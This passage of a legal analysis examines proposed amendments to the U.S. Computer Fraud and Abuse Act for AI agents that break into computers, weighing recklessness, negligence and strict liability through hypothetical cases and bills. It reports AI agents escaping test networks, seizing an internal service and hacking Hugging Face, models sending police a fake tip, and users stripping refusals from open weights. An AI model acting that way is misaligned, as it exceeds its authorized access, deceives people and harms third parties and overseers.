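Congress has ignored this difficulty before. The sentencing rules for (B) refer to the harm that an attempted offence would have caused, even though (B) requires only recklessness about damage. That reference makes some sense, because a hacker who fails to get past a hospital's firewall was still trying to get in. The operator clause requires no such purpose. If a laboratory runs a dangerous agent and the agent stays in its test network, the laboratory was only trying to run a test.

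The *Model Penal Code* offers one solution, since for attempt it treats believing that an act will cause a result the same as wanting it to. An operator who was certain that his agent would wipe a stranger's server would be guilty of an attempt even if the agent failed. This helps only if the clause requires him to know that harm *will* follow, because someone who knows only that it *can* has neither the purpose nor the belief.

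A person can also intend the entry while being only reckless about permission. Suppose the employee in case B tells the agent to log in to the supplier's system, suspecting that the firm has no right to, and the login fails because the password is out of date. For an attempt, the code requires purpose or belief about the result, but for surrounding circumstances, such as the lack of permission, it requires only the mental element set by the offence itself. The employee could therefore be guilty of attempting an offence that required only recklessness about permission. If the offence also required damage or loss, though, the prosecutor would have to show that the employee wanted or expected that harm.

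Conspiracy raises the same problem, because it requires an agreement to bring about a crime. Two managers who discuss the danger and go ahead, hoping that nothing happens, have agreed only to take a risk, so they would not be conspirators if the agent never hacked anyone. If it did hack someone, their conversation would be strong evidence of recklessness.

The sponsors may have intended something simpler. Roll Call reports that the bill would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies or users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Under present law, an operator who sends an agent to steal a competitor's files and fails has already attempted an ordinary hacking offence, and two people who plan it together have conspired. The language on attempt and conspiracy is sound for those cases, though it adds little. If Congress wants to punish people for creating a risk even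 when no harm follows, it would do better to create an endangerment offence, as states do with reckless driving, than to stretch the law of attempt.

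## The proposed offence for those who build agents

The developer offence presumably requires a hacking incident, because Murphy describes liability for such incidents in the press release that Targeted News Service carries. But neither of the offence's two fullest summaries mentions a victim, so it may already punish people for creating a risk. Mills writes that a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and "knew, or had reason to know," what its system could do. 葉 specifies that both the safeguards and the system's ability concern hacking, and that the liability is both criminal and civil. Read literally, these summaries would make a company liable for building a capable agent with poor safeguards even if the agent never touched anyone else's computer, though the sponsors probably don't intend that.

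### Why this is negligence and not recklessness

A developer who knows that its agent can hack, but honestly but foolishly believes that its safeguards will hold, is not reckless because it has not consciously disregarded a risk. It would still be guilty under this clause if a jury found the safeguards unreasonable. The clause requires the developer to know something about the agent's abilities, but does not require it to know about the danger that remains once the safeguards are in place.

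A builder needs only "reason to know" what the agent can do, not actual knowledge. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law of civil wrongs, a person has reason to know a fact if he has information from which someone of reasonable intelligence would infer it, even if he does not infer it himself. The Restatement distinguishes this from "should know", which also covers facts that a careful person would have gone looking for. Mills uses the first phrase, while 葉's Chinese, 應當知情, is closer to the second. Suppose customers have emailed a software company to complain that its agent logs in to other people's accounts, and nobody at the company has thought about what the emails mean. The company has reason to know that its agent can break in. If there were no emails and the company had never tested the agent, "should know" might still apply.

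Defence lawyers have one good argument for a narrower reading. Federal drug law punishes people who sell certain chemicals with "reasonable cause to believe" that the buyer will make drugs from them. In *United States v. Saffo* (2000), the Tenth Circuit interpreted those words as requiring something close to actual knowledge. But in *United States v. Kaur* (2004), the Ninth Circuit required only that a reasonable person who knew the same facts would have concluded that the buyer would make drugs. If Congress used "reason to know" without defining it, prosecutors might have to prove more about a developer's knowledge in Denver than in San Francisco.

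The sponsors want the phrase because, if only actual knowledge counted, a developer could protect itself by never testing its agents for hacking skills. The phrase hardly matters for the large laboratories, since they test for those skills and publish the results, so a case against one of them would be entirely about its safeguards. The lawyer Kajunju told Johnson that repeated incidents had put companies on notice. That argument is much stronger under the proposed offence than under the present statute, because a prosecutor would have to prove only that the developer knew what the agent could do, not that it knew about a particular break-in.

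This offence would change the outcome of Case A. The engineers have a good defence as operators, because they honestly believed that their test network was closed. As developers, however, they knew that the agent could hack, since the purpose of the test was to measure that ability, and a jury could easily find that a reasonable laboratory would have checked the connection first. When a company is both operator and developer, a prosecutor would choose the developer charge to avoid having to prove recklessness.

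Hawley's descriptions of the bill don't match the clause. According to Roll Call, he presented the bill as making AI firms liable for reckless design. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he was pushing for "strict developer liability", which would apply however careful a developer had been. The clause, as summarized, falls between these two standards. It resembles the AI LEAD Act, a product-liability bill that Hawley introduced in 2025. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) reports that the act would make developers liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable care". That language is ordinary in a bill about compensation, but using it in a criminal statute needs a separate justification.

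### Punishing carelessness as a crime

Federal law already contains a few crimes of negligence. Under the Clean Water Act, a person who negligently discharges pollutants into protected waters faces up to a year in prison, a fine of $2,500 to $25,000 for each day of the violation, or both. If he does it knowingly, the maximum prison term is three years.

*United States v. Hanousek* (1999) shows how far such an offence can extend. Edward Hanousek supervised a railway's rock-quarrying project beside the Skagway River in Alaska. An oil pipeline ran along the track, and workers had protected only part of it from heavy machinery. While Hanousek was at home, a contractor's employee struck an unprotected stretch with a backhoe, and an estimated 1,000 to 5,000 gallons of heating oil ran into the river. The Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction and six-month prison sentence. It held that ordinary negligence,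 the failure to take reasonable care that would support a civil suit, was enough to convict him.

Hanousek's case is the best precedent for the developer offence. Like a developer charged with that offence, he had left out a safeguard, and somebody else did the damage while he was away. But his missing safeguard was simple, and the contractor had already used it on another stretch of the pipe, whereas developers and their critics still disagree about which precautions work on agents.

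Under a harsher federal statute, a ship's captain or other crew member whose negligence causes a death faces up to ten years in prison. In 2019, 34 people died when the dive boat *Conception* burned off California at night. Its captain, Jerry Boylan, had not posted a watch, and a judge later sentenced him to four years. Courts disagree about how careless a defendant has to be under this statute. The judge in Boylan's case required gross negligence, a much worse lapse than an ordinary mistake, whereas the Fifth Circuit had accepted ordinary negligence in *United States v. O'Keefe* (2005).

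Supporters of the developer offence can argue that a recklessness standard gives a large company a reason to keep bad news from its leaders, because a prosecutor must find one person who saw the danger. A negligence standard removes that reason, since leaders who arranged not to hear of the danger would be judged by what a careful company would have known. Congress did not need this argument for boats and pipelines.

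Opponents can cite *Elonis v. United States* (2015), a case about threatening posts on Facebook. The Supreme Court reversed a conviction that rested on how a reasonable person would have understood the posts, and said that criminal conduct conventionally requires "awareness of some wrongdoing". The decision shows how unusual a negligence standard would be, but it does not stop Congress from choosing one, because the Court was interpreting a statute that named no mental element for the threat.

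The history of the CFAA is also an argument against the developer offence. Congress has kept careless entry out of the statute since 1986, and it punishes accidental damage only when the defendant broke in on purpose, which a developer who writes weak safeguards has not done. The *Model Penal Code* recognises crimes of negligence, but even those require a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, and neither summary of the developer offence includes a similar requirement.

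Negligence is a sensible basis for making developers pay for break-ins, but it is hard to justify sending them to prison for it when the typical harm is copied files and the cost of an investigation. Congress could limit the criminal offence to developers who consciously disregarded the risk, which would also make the offence match Hawley's description of it. It could keep a negligence crime for cases in which somebody dies.

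### Who decides what is reasonable

Without a definition in the bill, a jury would decide after hearing experts for each side. Criminal law allows that in principle. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected a claim that antitrust law was too vague. He observed that a man's fate often depends on whether he judges some matter of degree the way a jury later does. However, developers of agents have no equivalent to the century of decisions that an antitrust defendant can look up.

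Jurors would probably begin with what other developers do. Industry practice is useful evidence, but courts have long refused to let an industry set its own standard. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a gale because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable even though few tug companies supplied radios at the time, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

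Hand later put the comparison into a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A person is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, or *B* < *P* × *L*. In case B, the software company's office agent used a supplier's password that it had found in an old email. Suppose 10,000 firms use the agent, one firm in 10,000 will suffer such an incident, and each incident costs the victim $50,000. The expected harm across all customers is then $50,000. If the company can halve it by spending $20,000 to make the agent ask before using a password nobody gave it, that step prevents $25,000 of harm and the company is negligent to leave it out. No single customer would pay for the step, since each faces an expected harm of only $5. The best argument for a developer clause is that the developer can fix the problem once for every customer.

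The formula works less well for a frontier laboratory, because nobody can supply the numbers it requires. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes an "ongoing lack of effective safeguards" around the most capable systems. If that is right, a laboratory could adopt every known precaution and still run a serious risk. A jury would then have to decide whether "reasonable safeguards" means the best available ones, or whether a reasonable developer would not have built or released the agent until better ones existed.

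Companies' published safety policies offer a more specific standard. A developer that promised to halt a test if an agent left its network, but then carried on, would struggle to call its conduct reasonable. But if juries held companies to their promises, lawyers would advise them to promise less. The commitment that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September has a similar weakness. It lists "layers of controls and audits", according to Roll Call, but President Trump called it "morally binding", which suggests that nobody expected to enforce it in court.

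Witnesses at the Senate hearing were more concrete. LaCasse reports that Hobbhahn recommended giving qualified outside researchers the same access as employees, so that they can test models throughout development. He also wanted developers to monitor and control their agents and keep human-readable logs of the agents' reasoning. A prosecutor could check whether a developer had taken these steps, although logs are of little use unless someone reads them.

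Congress could leave the question to a government agency. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, by Representatives Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ) and Mike Lawler (R-NY), which would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish standards and best practices for securing agents. A separate House bill would require independent audits of large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Either would give jurors a better guide than conflicting expert testimony. However, standards take time to write and agents change quickly, so a developer might follow a published standard that everyone in the field knew was out of date. The fairest arrangement would treat compliance as strong evidence of reasonable care, which a prosecutor could still rebut.

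### Switching safeguards off for a test

Both OpenAI and the laboratory in case A removed or reduced their models' refusals before the tests that went wrong. A prosecutor would be tempted to tell the jury that the company had safeguards and turned them off.

That argument is mistaken because a model's refusals are only one safeguard. The developer has to remove them to find out how well the model could hack if somebody got round them. It can still guard against harm by running the test on an isolated network, with staff who watch the run and have the authority to stop it. Reducing the refusals is reasonable if those protections are sound, but it makes a failure to check them much worse.

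On that view, the laboratory in case A failed by not checking the connection. In OpenAI's case, the jury would focus most on the company's decision to resume testing on 7 July after tightening its controls. The prosecution would have to show that a reasonable developer would have done more.

The wording of the bill could change the answer. Stanciuc summarizes the developer offence as a failure to put reasonable limits on models' hacking skills. A laboratory testing a model without refusals has deliberately removed such limits, and on a strict reading, isolating the network would not make up for that. 葉's version refers to safeguards to prevent hacking attacks, which could include isolation and monitoring, and Congress would do better to follow that version.

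### The 2001 bar on suits over negligent design

The civil part of the developer offence faces an obstacle in section 1030(g) of the CFAA, which lets victims sue. Since the USA PATRIOT Act, that subsection has barred suits under it for "the negligent design or manufacture" of computer hardware, software or firmware.

Congress passed the final version of that Act within days of its introduction and without a committee report, so the reason has to be inferred. The most likely reason is *Shaw v. Toshiba* (1999). Buyers of Toshiba laptops complained that faulty code in the floppy-disk controller could corrupt their data without warning. A federal judge in Texas accepted that the CFAA could apply to a manufacturer that shipped such code, and Toshiba settled for about $2.1 billion. Buyers then brought similar suits against other computer makers. The industry had an interest in stopping these suits,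 but it also had a reasonable argument against them. Nearly all software has flaws and most intruders exploit one, so the victim of almost any hack could have sued the company that wrote the program as well as the hacker.

The sentence prohibits claims that the rest of the statute barely permits. A plaintiff under § 1030(g) must show a violation of the CFAA, and no current violation consists of careless design. Even the Toshiba buyers had to allege intentional damage. The developer offence would be the first violation to consist largely of negligent design, so the bar would begin to have a practical effect.

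Repealing the sentence would affect products other than agents, because owners of ordinary devices might try to revive the theory in the Toshiba case. Most would fail, because they would still have to prove a violation. An exception for AI agents would be neater. Congress could get the same result by putting the new claim in a separate subsection, because the sentence bars only actions "under this subsection". For the same reason, it would not affect criminal charges, or suits by state attorneys general if the bill authorised those separately.

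If Congress added the offence without changing the bar, courts would have to reconcile them. Judges are reluctant to find that a new statute has silently repealed an old one, but they also prefer a later, more specific provision to an earlier, general one. A plaintiff would add that the promise of civil liability would mean nothing if the bar defeated every claim, but a court could give effect to both provisions. It could allow suits against developers who knew that their agents could hack and that the safeguards were inadequate, since that is worse than negligence, and dismiss suits against those who merely had reason to know. Victims would then have to prove more about what a developer knew to recover damages than a prosecutor would to get a conviction. Ohm's proposal for a right to sue developers and deployers under the CFAA, which LaCasse reports, would also require a change to the bar.

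### When somebody else changes or misuses the agent

If the offence requires a hacking incident, the prosecutor must prove that the missing safeguard caused it. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a case about a drug dealer whose customer died, the Supreme Court held that a harm ordinarily "results from" an act only if it would not have happened without that act. A developer would therefore not be liable if the incident would have happened even with the safeguard. Courts also ask whether the causal link is close enough to hold the defendant responsible fairly, and a deliberate act by someone else often breaks that link.

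In the law of civil wrongs, a defendant who fails to guard against a particular kind of misuse cannot escape liability because that misuse occurred. 葉 reports that Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, told the senators about a model that had guided attackers into a water utility's control network, where they tried more than 2,800 logins. Safeguards against hacking are meant to prevent such attacks, so the attackers' malice would be a weak defence for the developer in a civil suit. Criminal courts are more cautious about blaming one person for another's deliberate crime, and the bill would need to specify whether it covers agents that help human attackers or only agents that break in on their own.

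In case C, a volunteer publishes a free agent framework. A stranger connects it to a company's AI model and gives the agent a task, and the agent wipes a third party's server during the task. The volunteer and the company might both count as developers, because the volunteer built part of the agent and the company built the model inside it.

Suppose first that the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, and that the stranger runs it on his own machine. The company knew from testing what the model could do. It had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can remove such refusals, a process that 葉 calls model ablation. If the stranger did that, the company has a strong argument that weak refusals did not cause the harm, since he would have removed better ones too. The prosecutor could only answer that a reasonable company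 would not have published the weights at all. If a jury accepted that answer, the clause would become a ban on publishing capable models, and Congress ought to decide openly whether to impose one. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that they strengthen defence, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that they do.

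The company's position is weaker if the stranger left the refusals in place. The jury would then have to decide whether the refusals were good enough on the day of publication, because the company could not improve his copy afterwards.

If the company instead keeps the model on its own servers and the stranger pays to use it, the company can watch for suspicious activity, block the account and correct the model overnight. A reasonable company would do some of those things, so there are more ways to fall short. Causation is also easier to prove. If the agent probed the server for an hour before wiping it, and an ordinary monitor would have raised an alarm in the first ten minutes, having a monitor would have prevented the damage. The company's logs would help to establish this, though they might equally show that it did everything it could.

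A company that keeps control of its model is thus easier to convict than one that releases the weights, unless the release itself counts as the failure. Section 1030(g) would widen this gap in civil cases because it bars suits for negligent design of software. That bar seems to cover releasing the weights of a model that is poor at refusing harmful requests, but not failing to monitor a running service.

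The volunteer's position is nearly the same in both versions. What the agent could do depended on a model he neither chose nor built, though he knew people would connect capable ones. The obvious safeguard was making the agent ask before deleting anything, which would have taken him an afternoon to add. He should be safe if he included it and the stranger removed it. If he left it out, it is no defence that he published the code for free or had never heard of the stranger, and a prosecutor would need only to persuade a jury that a reasonable programmer would have included the safeguard.

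## Other ways to word an amendment

There are alternatives to the Hawley–Murphy bill for dealing with agents that break into computers. Ohm has suggested giving victims a new right to sue, and LawAI, a legal research institute, has suggested placing legal duties on the agents themselves. Sokhansanj also thinks Congress may need to act. A much smaller amendment could change a single word of an existing offence. No legislator appears to have proposed one, but hypothetical wordings show how much its effect would depend on the word Congress chose.

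### Ohm's proposals

LaCasse reports that Ohm raised the possibility of amending the CFAA so that consumers could sue developers and deployers for damages and losses if an agent commits a cyberattack. A deployer is roughly the same as an operator. In statutory form, the idea might read:

> A person who suffers damage or loss because an AI agent enters a protected computer without authorization may sue its developer or operator.

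Suits under § 1030(g) require a violation of the CFAA, and a break-in that no human intended does not violate it. The new right to sue would therefore have to depend on the break-in itself rather than on an offence. Congress would also have to specify how much fault a victim must prove. Ohm recommended strict liability separately, for the gravest harms, which suggests that he would require some fault in other cases. The most likely standard is negligence, which would require the victim to prove that the agent got in without permission, that this caused damage or loss, and that the defendant had not taken reasonable care.

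This would newly expose companies to lawsuits if they were careless but neither intended nor foresaw a break-in, such as the laboratory in case A. It resembles the Hawley–Murphy developer offence without the criminal penalties, so it avoids the objection to imprisoning people for carelessness. If Ohm meant "consumers" literally, the word would exclude Hugging Face and security companies, which are not consumers in the ordinary sense. Section 1030(g) lets any person sue, and there is no obvious reason to be narrower here.

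Ohm's second recommendation was strict liability for developers and deployers when a cyber incident involving AI causes serious physical injury or death. Liu adds damage to critical infrastructure to the list. A possible wording is:

> The developer and operator of an AI agent are liable, without proof of fault, for death or serious injury caused by its unauthorized access.

Under the strict liability Ohm suggested, a victim would have to prove only that a break-in happened and that it caused an injury. Courts already apply a similar rule to people who blast rock, because blasting is dangerous however carefully they do it, and one could say the same of an agent that is good at hacking. Liu mentions the suggestion next to a discussion of criminal intent, but Ohm probably meant civil liability, since LaCasse reports it alongside the right to sue. A criminal version would be harsher than anything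 in the Hawley–Murphy bill.

Neither Hugging Face nor the other known victims of the 2026 break-ins reported any injuries, so this rule would not have applied to them. The attack on a water utility that Gaudette described to the senators is closer to a case the rule might cover. According to Liu, the utility was in Monterrey, Mexico, and the attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. If the attackers had got in and poisoned someone, a broad version of the rule would have made the model's developer pay, even though human criminals had chosen the target. The wording above probably would not have made the developer pay, because it applies only to an agent's own access. Congress would have to decide whether developers should insure the public against criminals who misuse their models.

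### Putting the duty on the agent

LawAI proposes making AI agents "legal actors", which would have legal duties but no rights. It would then be as true to say that an agent had violated a statute as to say that Jane Doe had. The proposal concerns law in general and is not a draft amendment to the CFAA, but Congress could apply it there in a few words:

> In this section, "whoever" includes an AI agent.

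Another amendment could extend "whoever" to cover programs, which would reverse the Ninth Circuit's reading that the word means a person or a company. A prosecutor would still have to establish what counts as intent in a program, and a court would have nobody to punish. The change would matter mainly because a court could then hold an operator liable for its agent's wrongs, whether or not the operator was at fault, as it holds employers liable for their staff's. If Congress wants that result, it would do better to make operators liable directly, so that courts don't have to decide what a program intended.

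### Reviving the reckless-release clause

Congress could bring back the substance of the 1994 misdemeanor by adding a second version of offence (A), which punishes people who send code to cause damage on purpose. This hypothetical wording needs only one new word, in italics:

> Knowingly causes the transmission of a program or command and, as a result, *recklessly* causes damage without authorization.

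As in 1994, the prosecutor would have to prove a knowing transmission and recklessness about the damage, but would not have to prove entry. Starting an agent and giving it a job would probably count as a transmission, because the present offence does not require the program to go to the victim's machine. The defence would answer that the agent issued the harmful command without the defendant's knowledge.

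The wording does not mention AI, which meets Bailey's objection. It would therefore apply to anyone who sends out software while suspecting that it may do serious harm. That includes the volunteer in case C, if he had realised that agents built with his framework might wipe servers and published it anyway. But the clause would not cover agents that only copy files, as most of those in the 2026 incidents did.

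### Lowering the access element

The second hypothetical amendment changes the first word of § 1030(a)(5)(B), which now requires intentional access:

> *Recklessly* accesses a protected computer without authorization and, as a result, recklessly causes damage.

The prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant was reckless about both the entry and the damage. An operator who expected his agent to look around in other people's systems, but had no reason to think it would break anything, would be reckless only about the entry. The defendant would also have to be the person who accessed the computer. After the decision in Perplexity's case, that is probably whoever uses the agent, so the amendment would cover operators but seldom developers. It would also apply to people who don't use an agent, such as a man who suspects that part of a website is private, enters it anyway and crashes the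 site with a risky command.

Like the release clause, this wording requires damage. To cover agents that only copy files, Congress would have to make the same change to § 1030(a)(2), the offence of obtaining information. That version would apply to many more people, but it also best fits the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's agents obtained information, so a trial would be about whether anyone at the company was reckless in restarting the tests.

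### Treating the agent's access as the operator's

Techdirt reads the Perplexity decision as holding that a person does the accessing, and calls working out which person "the challenging part". A hypothetical attribution rule would answer that:

> An AI agent's access to a computer is the access of the person who operates it.

The effect of this wording would depend on how the amendment defined "operates". If only the customer operates Perplexity's Assistant, the rule would repeat what the Ninth Circuit held. If Perplexity operates it too, Amazon could again argue that Perplexity had entered its servers.

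For agents that nobody told to break in, the rule would change very little. The laboratory in case A would have accessed the stranger's system, but not intentionally, and the prosecutor would still lose. Congress could get round that by attributing more:

> An AI agent's access, and its purpose in gaining access, are those of the person who operates it.

The prosecutor would then need to prove only what the agent did and what it was trying to do, presumably from its logs. In case B, the small firm could be guilty of a crime that nobody there had thought of. This is the hardest of the criminal wordings to justify. An employer's criminal liability at least starts with an employee who had a guilty mind, whereas this rule would treat a program's text as a guilty mind.

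### The wordings applied to the four cases

The table assumes that nobody in cases A and B foresaw a break-in, that the tester in case D knew one was likely, and that his agent copied files from a stranger's system without damaging them. It also assumes that "recklessly" in the Hawley–Murphy operator clause describes the operator, and that Ohm's proposed right to sue requires negligence.

| Wording | Status | A: laboratory test | B: office agent | C: free framework | D: penetration tester |
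|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy operator clause | Announced | No crime | No crime | Stranger guilty if he saw the risk | Tester probably guilty |
| Hawley–Murphy developer clause | Announced | Laboratory probably guilty | Software company may be guilty | Volunteer and model company may be guilty | Agent's developer may be guilty |
| Ohm's right to sue | Proposed | Laboratory probably pays | Software company may pay | Stranger, volunteer or model company may pay | Tester probably pays |
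| Ohm's strict liability | Proposed | Nobody pays | Nobody pays | Operator and developers pay if the wiped server causes serious injury | Nobody pays |
| Reckless release | Hypothetical | No crime, because no damage | No crime, because no damage | Stranger or volunteer guilty if he saw the risk | No crime, because no damage |
| Reckless access in (a)(5)(B) | Hypothetical | No crime | No crime | Stranger guilty if he saw the risks of entry and damage | No crime, because no damage |
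| Reckless access in (a)(2) | Hypothetical | No crime | No crime | Stranger guilty if he saw the risk and the agent obtained information | Tester probably guilty |
| Agent's access attributed to operator | Hypothetical | No crime | No crime | No crime | No crime |
| Agent's access and purpose attributed to operator | Hypothetical | Laboratory guilty if the agent's purpose was to enter a real system | Firm guilty if the agent's purpose was unauthorized entry | Stranger guilty on the same condition | Tester guilty on the same condition |

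LawAI's approach would produce much the same results as the last row, though probably through civil liability. Nobody in cases A or B would be convicted under any wording that requires recklessness, because the people involved never saw the danger. Legislators who want the law to cover incidents like Anthropic's, which case A resembles, have to accept negligence or strict liability, and both are easier to justify in civil law than in criminal law.

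### The case for leaving criminal law alone

Ohm thinks negligence law, product-liability law, and federal and state laws against unfair or deceptive practices may apply to break-ins by agents, but he still wants Congress to legislate. Others think existing law is enough, or that Congress should change only the civil law.

One advantage of judge-made rules over a statute is that they don't depend on a particular technology. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Wargames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap*, a commentary on Amazon's case, argues that the interests Amazon wants to protect belong to property and contract law. Courts had worked out the main principles of both long before Congress passed the CFAA. On this view, an amendment about agents would repeat the mistake of writing special rules for technology that will soon change.

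Some experts who spoke to Johnson favoured the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, which could treat a break-in by an agent as an unfair practice. The commission would have to show that the practice was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and that its benefits did not outweigh the injury. It would not have to show that anyone intended the break-in. However, the commission generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, and must instead obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

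The White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules, as Bessent and Sacks have argued. On 9 October its new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and fix any harm, according to Stanciuc. It did so after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing. The group warned that it would not tolerate delays, but a warning does not give victims grounds to sue or prosecutors grounds to bring charges.

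A House subcommittee considered the question on 2 December. White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that members thought current legislation might be adequate for enforcement. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws, while Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI companies and press for new regulation.

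Two bills would change only the civil law. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley sponsors with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to bring product-liability claims, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. The sponsors had chatbots and children in mind, and Reason (2025) lists emotional distress among the harms the bill covers. A company whose server was wiped is a less obvious plaintiff, although product-liability law has long protected bystanders as well as buyers.

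The CLAIM Act, a draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), is more relevant to the problem. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The laboratory in case A would then have to pay for any harm the draft covers, whether or not it should have checked the connection. The same would apply to the software company in case B, though the draft seems to offer little against a careless operator.

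### Whether lawsuits would cover and deter rogue agents

Civil law does leave a gap, though Weil overstates it in warning that nobody could be liable. In many states, a plaintiff cannot recover financial losses for negligence unless the defendant also injured someone or damaged property. In case A, the stranger's only loss may be the bill for an investigation. The older claim of trespass to chattels, or interference with someone's belongings, requires an intentional act. The California Supreme Court also held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that this claim does not cover electronic messages that neither damage a computer nor impair its operation.

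Consumer-protection law may not fill the gap either. MLex (2026) reports that some observers think state consumer laws are a poor fit for internal tests of products that a company is not selling. Hugging Face had not bought the agents that attacked it, and OpenAI was not offering them to anyone. It is also unclear whether the company that built an agent or the business that used it should pay. California's AB 316 prevents defendants in civil suits from blaming the AI's autonomy, but it does not create a new claim.

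Deterrence depends on victims finding out. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, told the Senate hearing that companies may never publicly report many incidents. In the example of the 50,000 test runs, a $20,000 check of the network cost far less than the $250,000 of expected harm. But the laboratory would pay for all that harm only if every victim sued and won. If only one victim in 20 found out, the laboratory would expect to pay $12,500, so skipping the check would save it money.

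The effect of damages also depends on the defendant's wealth. The volunteer in case C could not pay for a wiped server, while the $8,000 bill in case B would be trivial for a large laboratory. Prison deters rich executives more than damages do, because their company cannot serve the sentence for them. But a prosecutor cannot charge a break-in that nobody has discovered, so hidden incidents are a better argument for a duty to report them than for a new crime.

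The AI Kill Switch Act includes such a duty. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes it as a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require top AI companies to report incidents and to build the means to shut down, slow or suspend their most powerful systems. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order them to shut down or slow models the government considers too dangerous. If the duty covers incidents inside a company's own network, OpenAI might have had to report that its agents took control of an internal service on 5 July, several days before they broke into Hugging Face. The bill would not affect the small firm, the volunteer or the penetration tester, since it applies only to the largest developers.

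## Whether the amendments would reach too many people

Opponents of a recklessness standard can argue that the CFAA's central terms are vague and that courts and prosecutors have applied them to conduct well beyond break-ins. They can add that the intent requirement has been the main limit on this expansion, so if Congress lowers it for a technology that millions of people use, it will expose people whom nobody would call hackers. The statute's history supports the complaints about vagueness and expansion, but it gives much less support to the claim that the intent requirement restrained prosecutors. This affects which protections ordinary users of agents would need.

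### Vague terms and broad readings

The CFAA punishes access "without authorization" but never defines authorization. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, complains in its 2025 briefing *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* that a law against break-ins gradually became a tool for enforcing written rules such as a website's terms of service.

The best-known example is *United States v. Drew* (2009). Lori Drew, an adult, used a MySpace profile of an invented sixteen-year-old boy to befriend and then reject a thirteen-year-old girl, who killed herself. MySpace's terms required truthful registration details, so prosecutors argued that Drew had used its computers without authorization. A jury convicted her of two misdemeanors. The judge set the verdict aside because ordinary people would not expect a breach of contract to be a crime, and the police would have no guidance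 on which breaches to pursue. Matwyshyn and Pell (2019) point out in *Broken* that hardly anyone could comply with such a rule. They estimate that an average reader would need about ten hours to read the agreements behind a Facebook account, and note that even Chief Justice John Roberts has admitted he doesn't read such agreements.

Employees faced similar charges. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had looked up Social Security records for non-work reasons, while the Fourth and Ninth Circuits refused to treat breaches of workplace computer policies as hacking. Matwyshyn and Pell add that courts use civil and criminal CFAA decisions interchangeably, so a company that wins an aggressive lawsuit against a former employee may also broaden what counts as a crime. The Hawley–Murphy bill would create the same risk because it attaches civil and criminal liability to the same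 words.

The prosecution of Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist, is a different kind of warning. Swartz used the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's network to download millions of articles from JSTOR, a digital library of academic journals. When JSTOR and the university blocked his computer, he changed its network identifiers, and he later connected a laptop in a wiring closet. By September 2012 he faced 13 felony counts, including one for recklessly damaging a protected computer. He killed himself in January 2013, before trial, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

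Swartz had bypassed several blocks, so calling his access unauthorized was much easier to justify than in Drew's case. The stronger complaint is about severity. EFF objects that the CFAA's offences overlap with other laws, which lets prosecutors charge the same behaviour several times and use the possible sentences to press for a guilty plea. A new recklessness offence would give prosecutors another count to add. Aaron's Law, a bill Representative Zoe Lofgren introduced in 2013, would have limited unauthorized access to knowingly bypassing a technical or physical barrier, but Congress did not pass it.

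### What *Van Buren* narrowed and what it left open

In *Van Buren*, the case of a police sergeant who looked up a license plate for money, the Supreme Court voted six to three to end prosecutions that depended only on a user's bad purpose. The majority said the government's reading would have criminalized a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", such as embellishing a dating profile or using a pseudonym on Facebook. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, reports the dissenters' reply that the majority was judging a 1980s law by how people use computers now.

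The Court compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down, but it did not decide what can serve as a gate. A password clearly can, but as EFF points out, it is still an open question whether a contract term can. The Ninth Circuit held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) that collecting data from a public website against its owner's wishes probably does not violate the CFAA. However, it kept an earlier rule that lets the owner of a site that isn't fully public use the CFAA against someone the owner has personally told to stay out.

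This uncertainty affects everyday uses of agents. Suppose a shopper sends an agent into her own account on a site whose terms forbid agents. Zefang Wu, in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, argues that she does not lose her permission to access the account by using an agent, and that a technical block against agents is a term of service in another form. If courts agreed, she would not be liable whatever mental element Congress chose. But courts have not settled the point, and deliberately evading a block looks more like unauthorized access than breaching an unread contract does.

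### How much intent has protected people

The intent requirement did not protect Drew, who knew that she was using MySpace and that the profile was false. In *Van Buren*, Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that this requirement already narrowed the statute. The majority was still concerned that the government's reading would cover an employee who sends a personal email or reads the news on a work computer. The judges who narrowed the CFAA did so mainly by limiting what counts as unauthorized.

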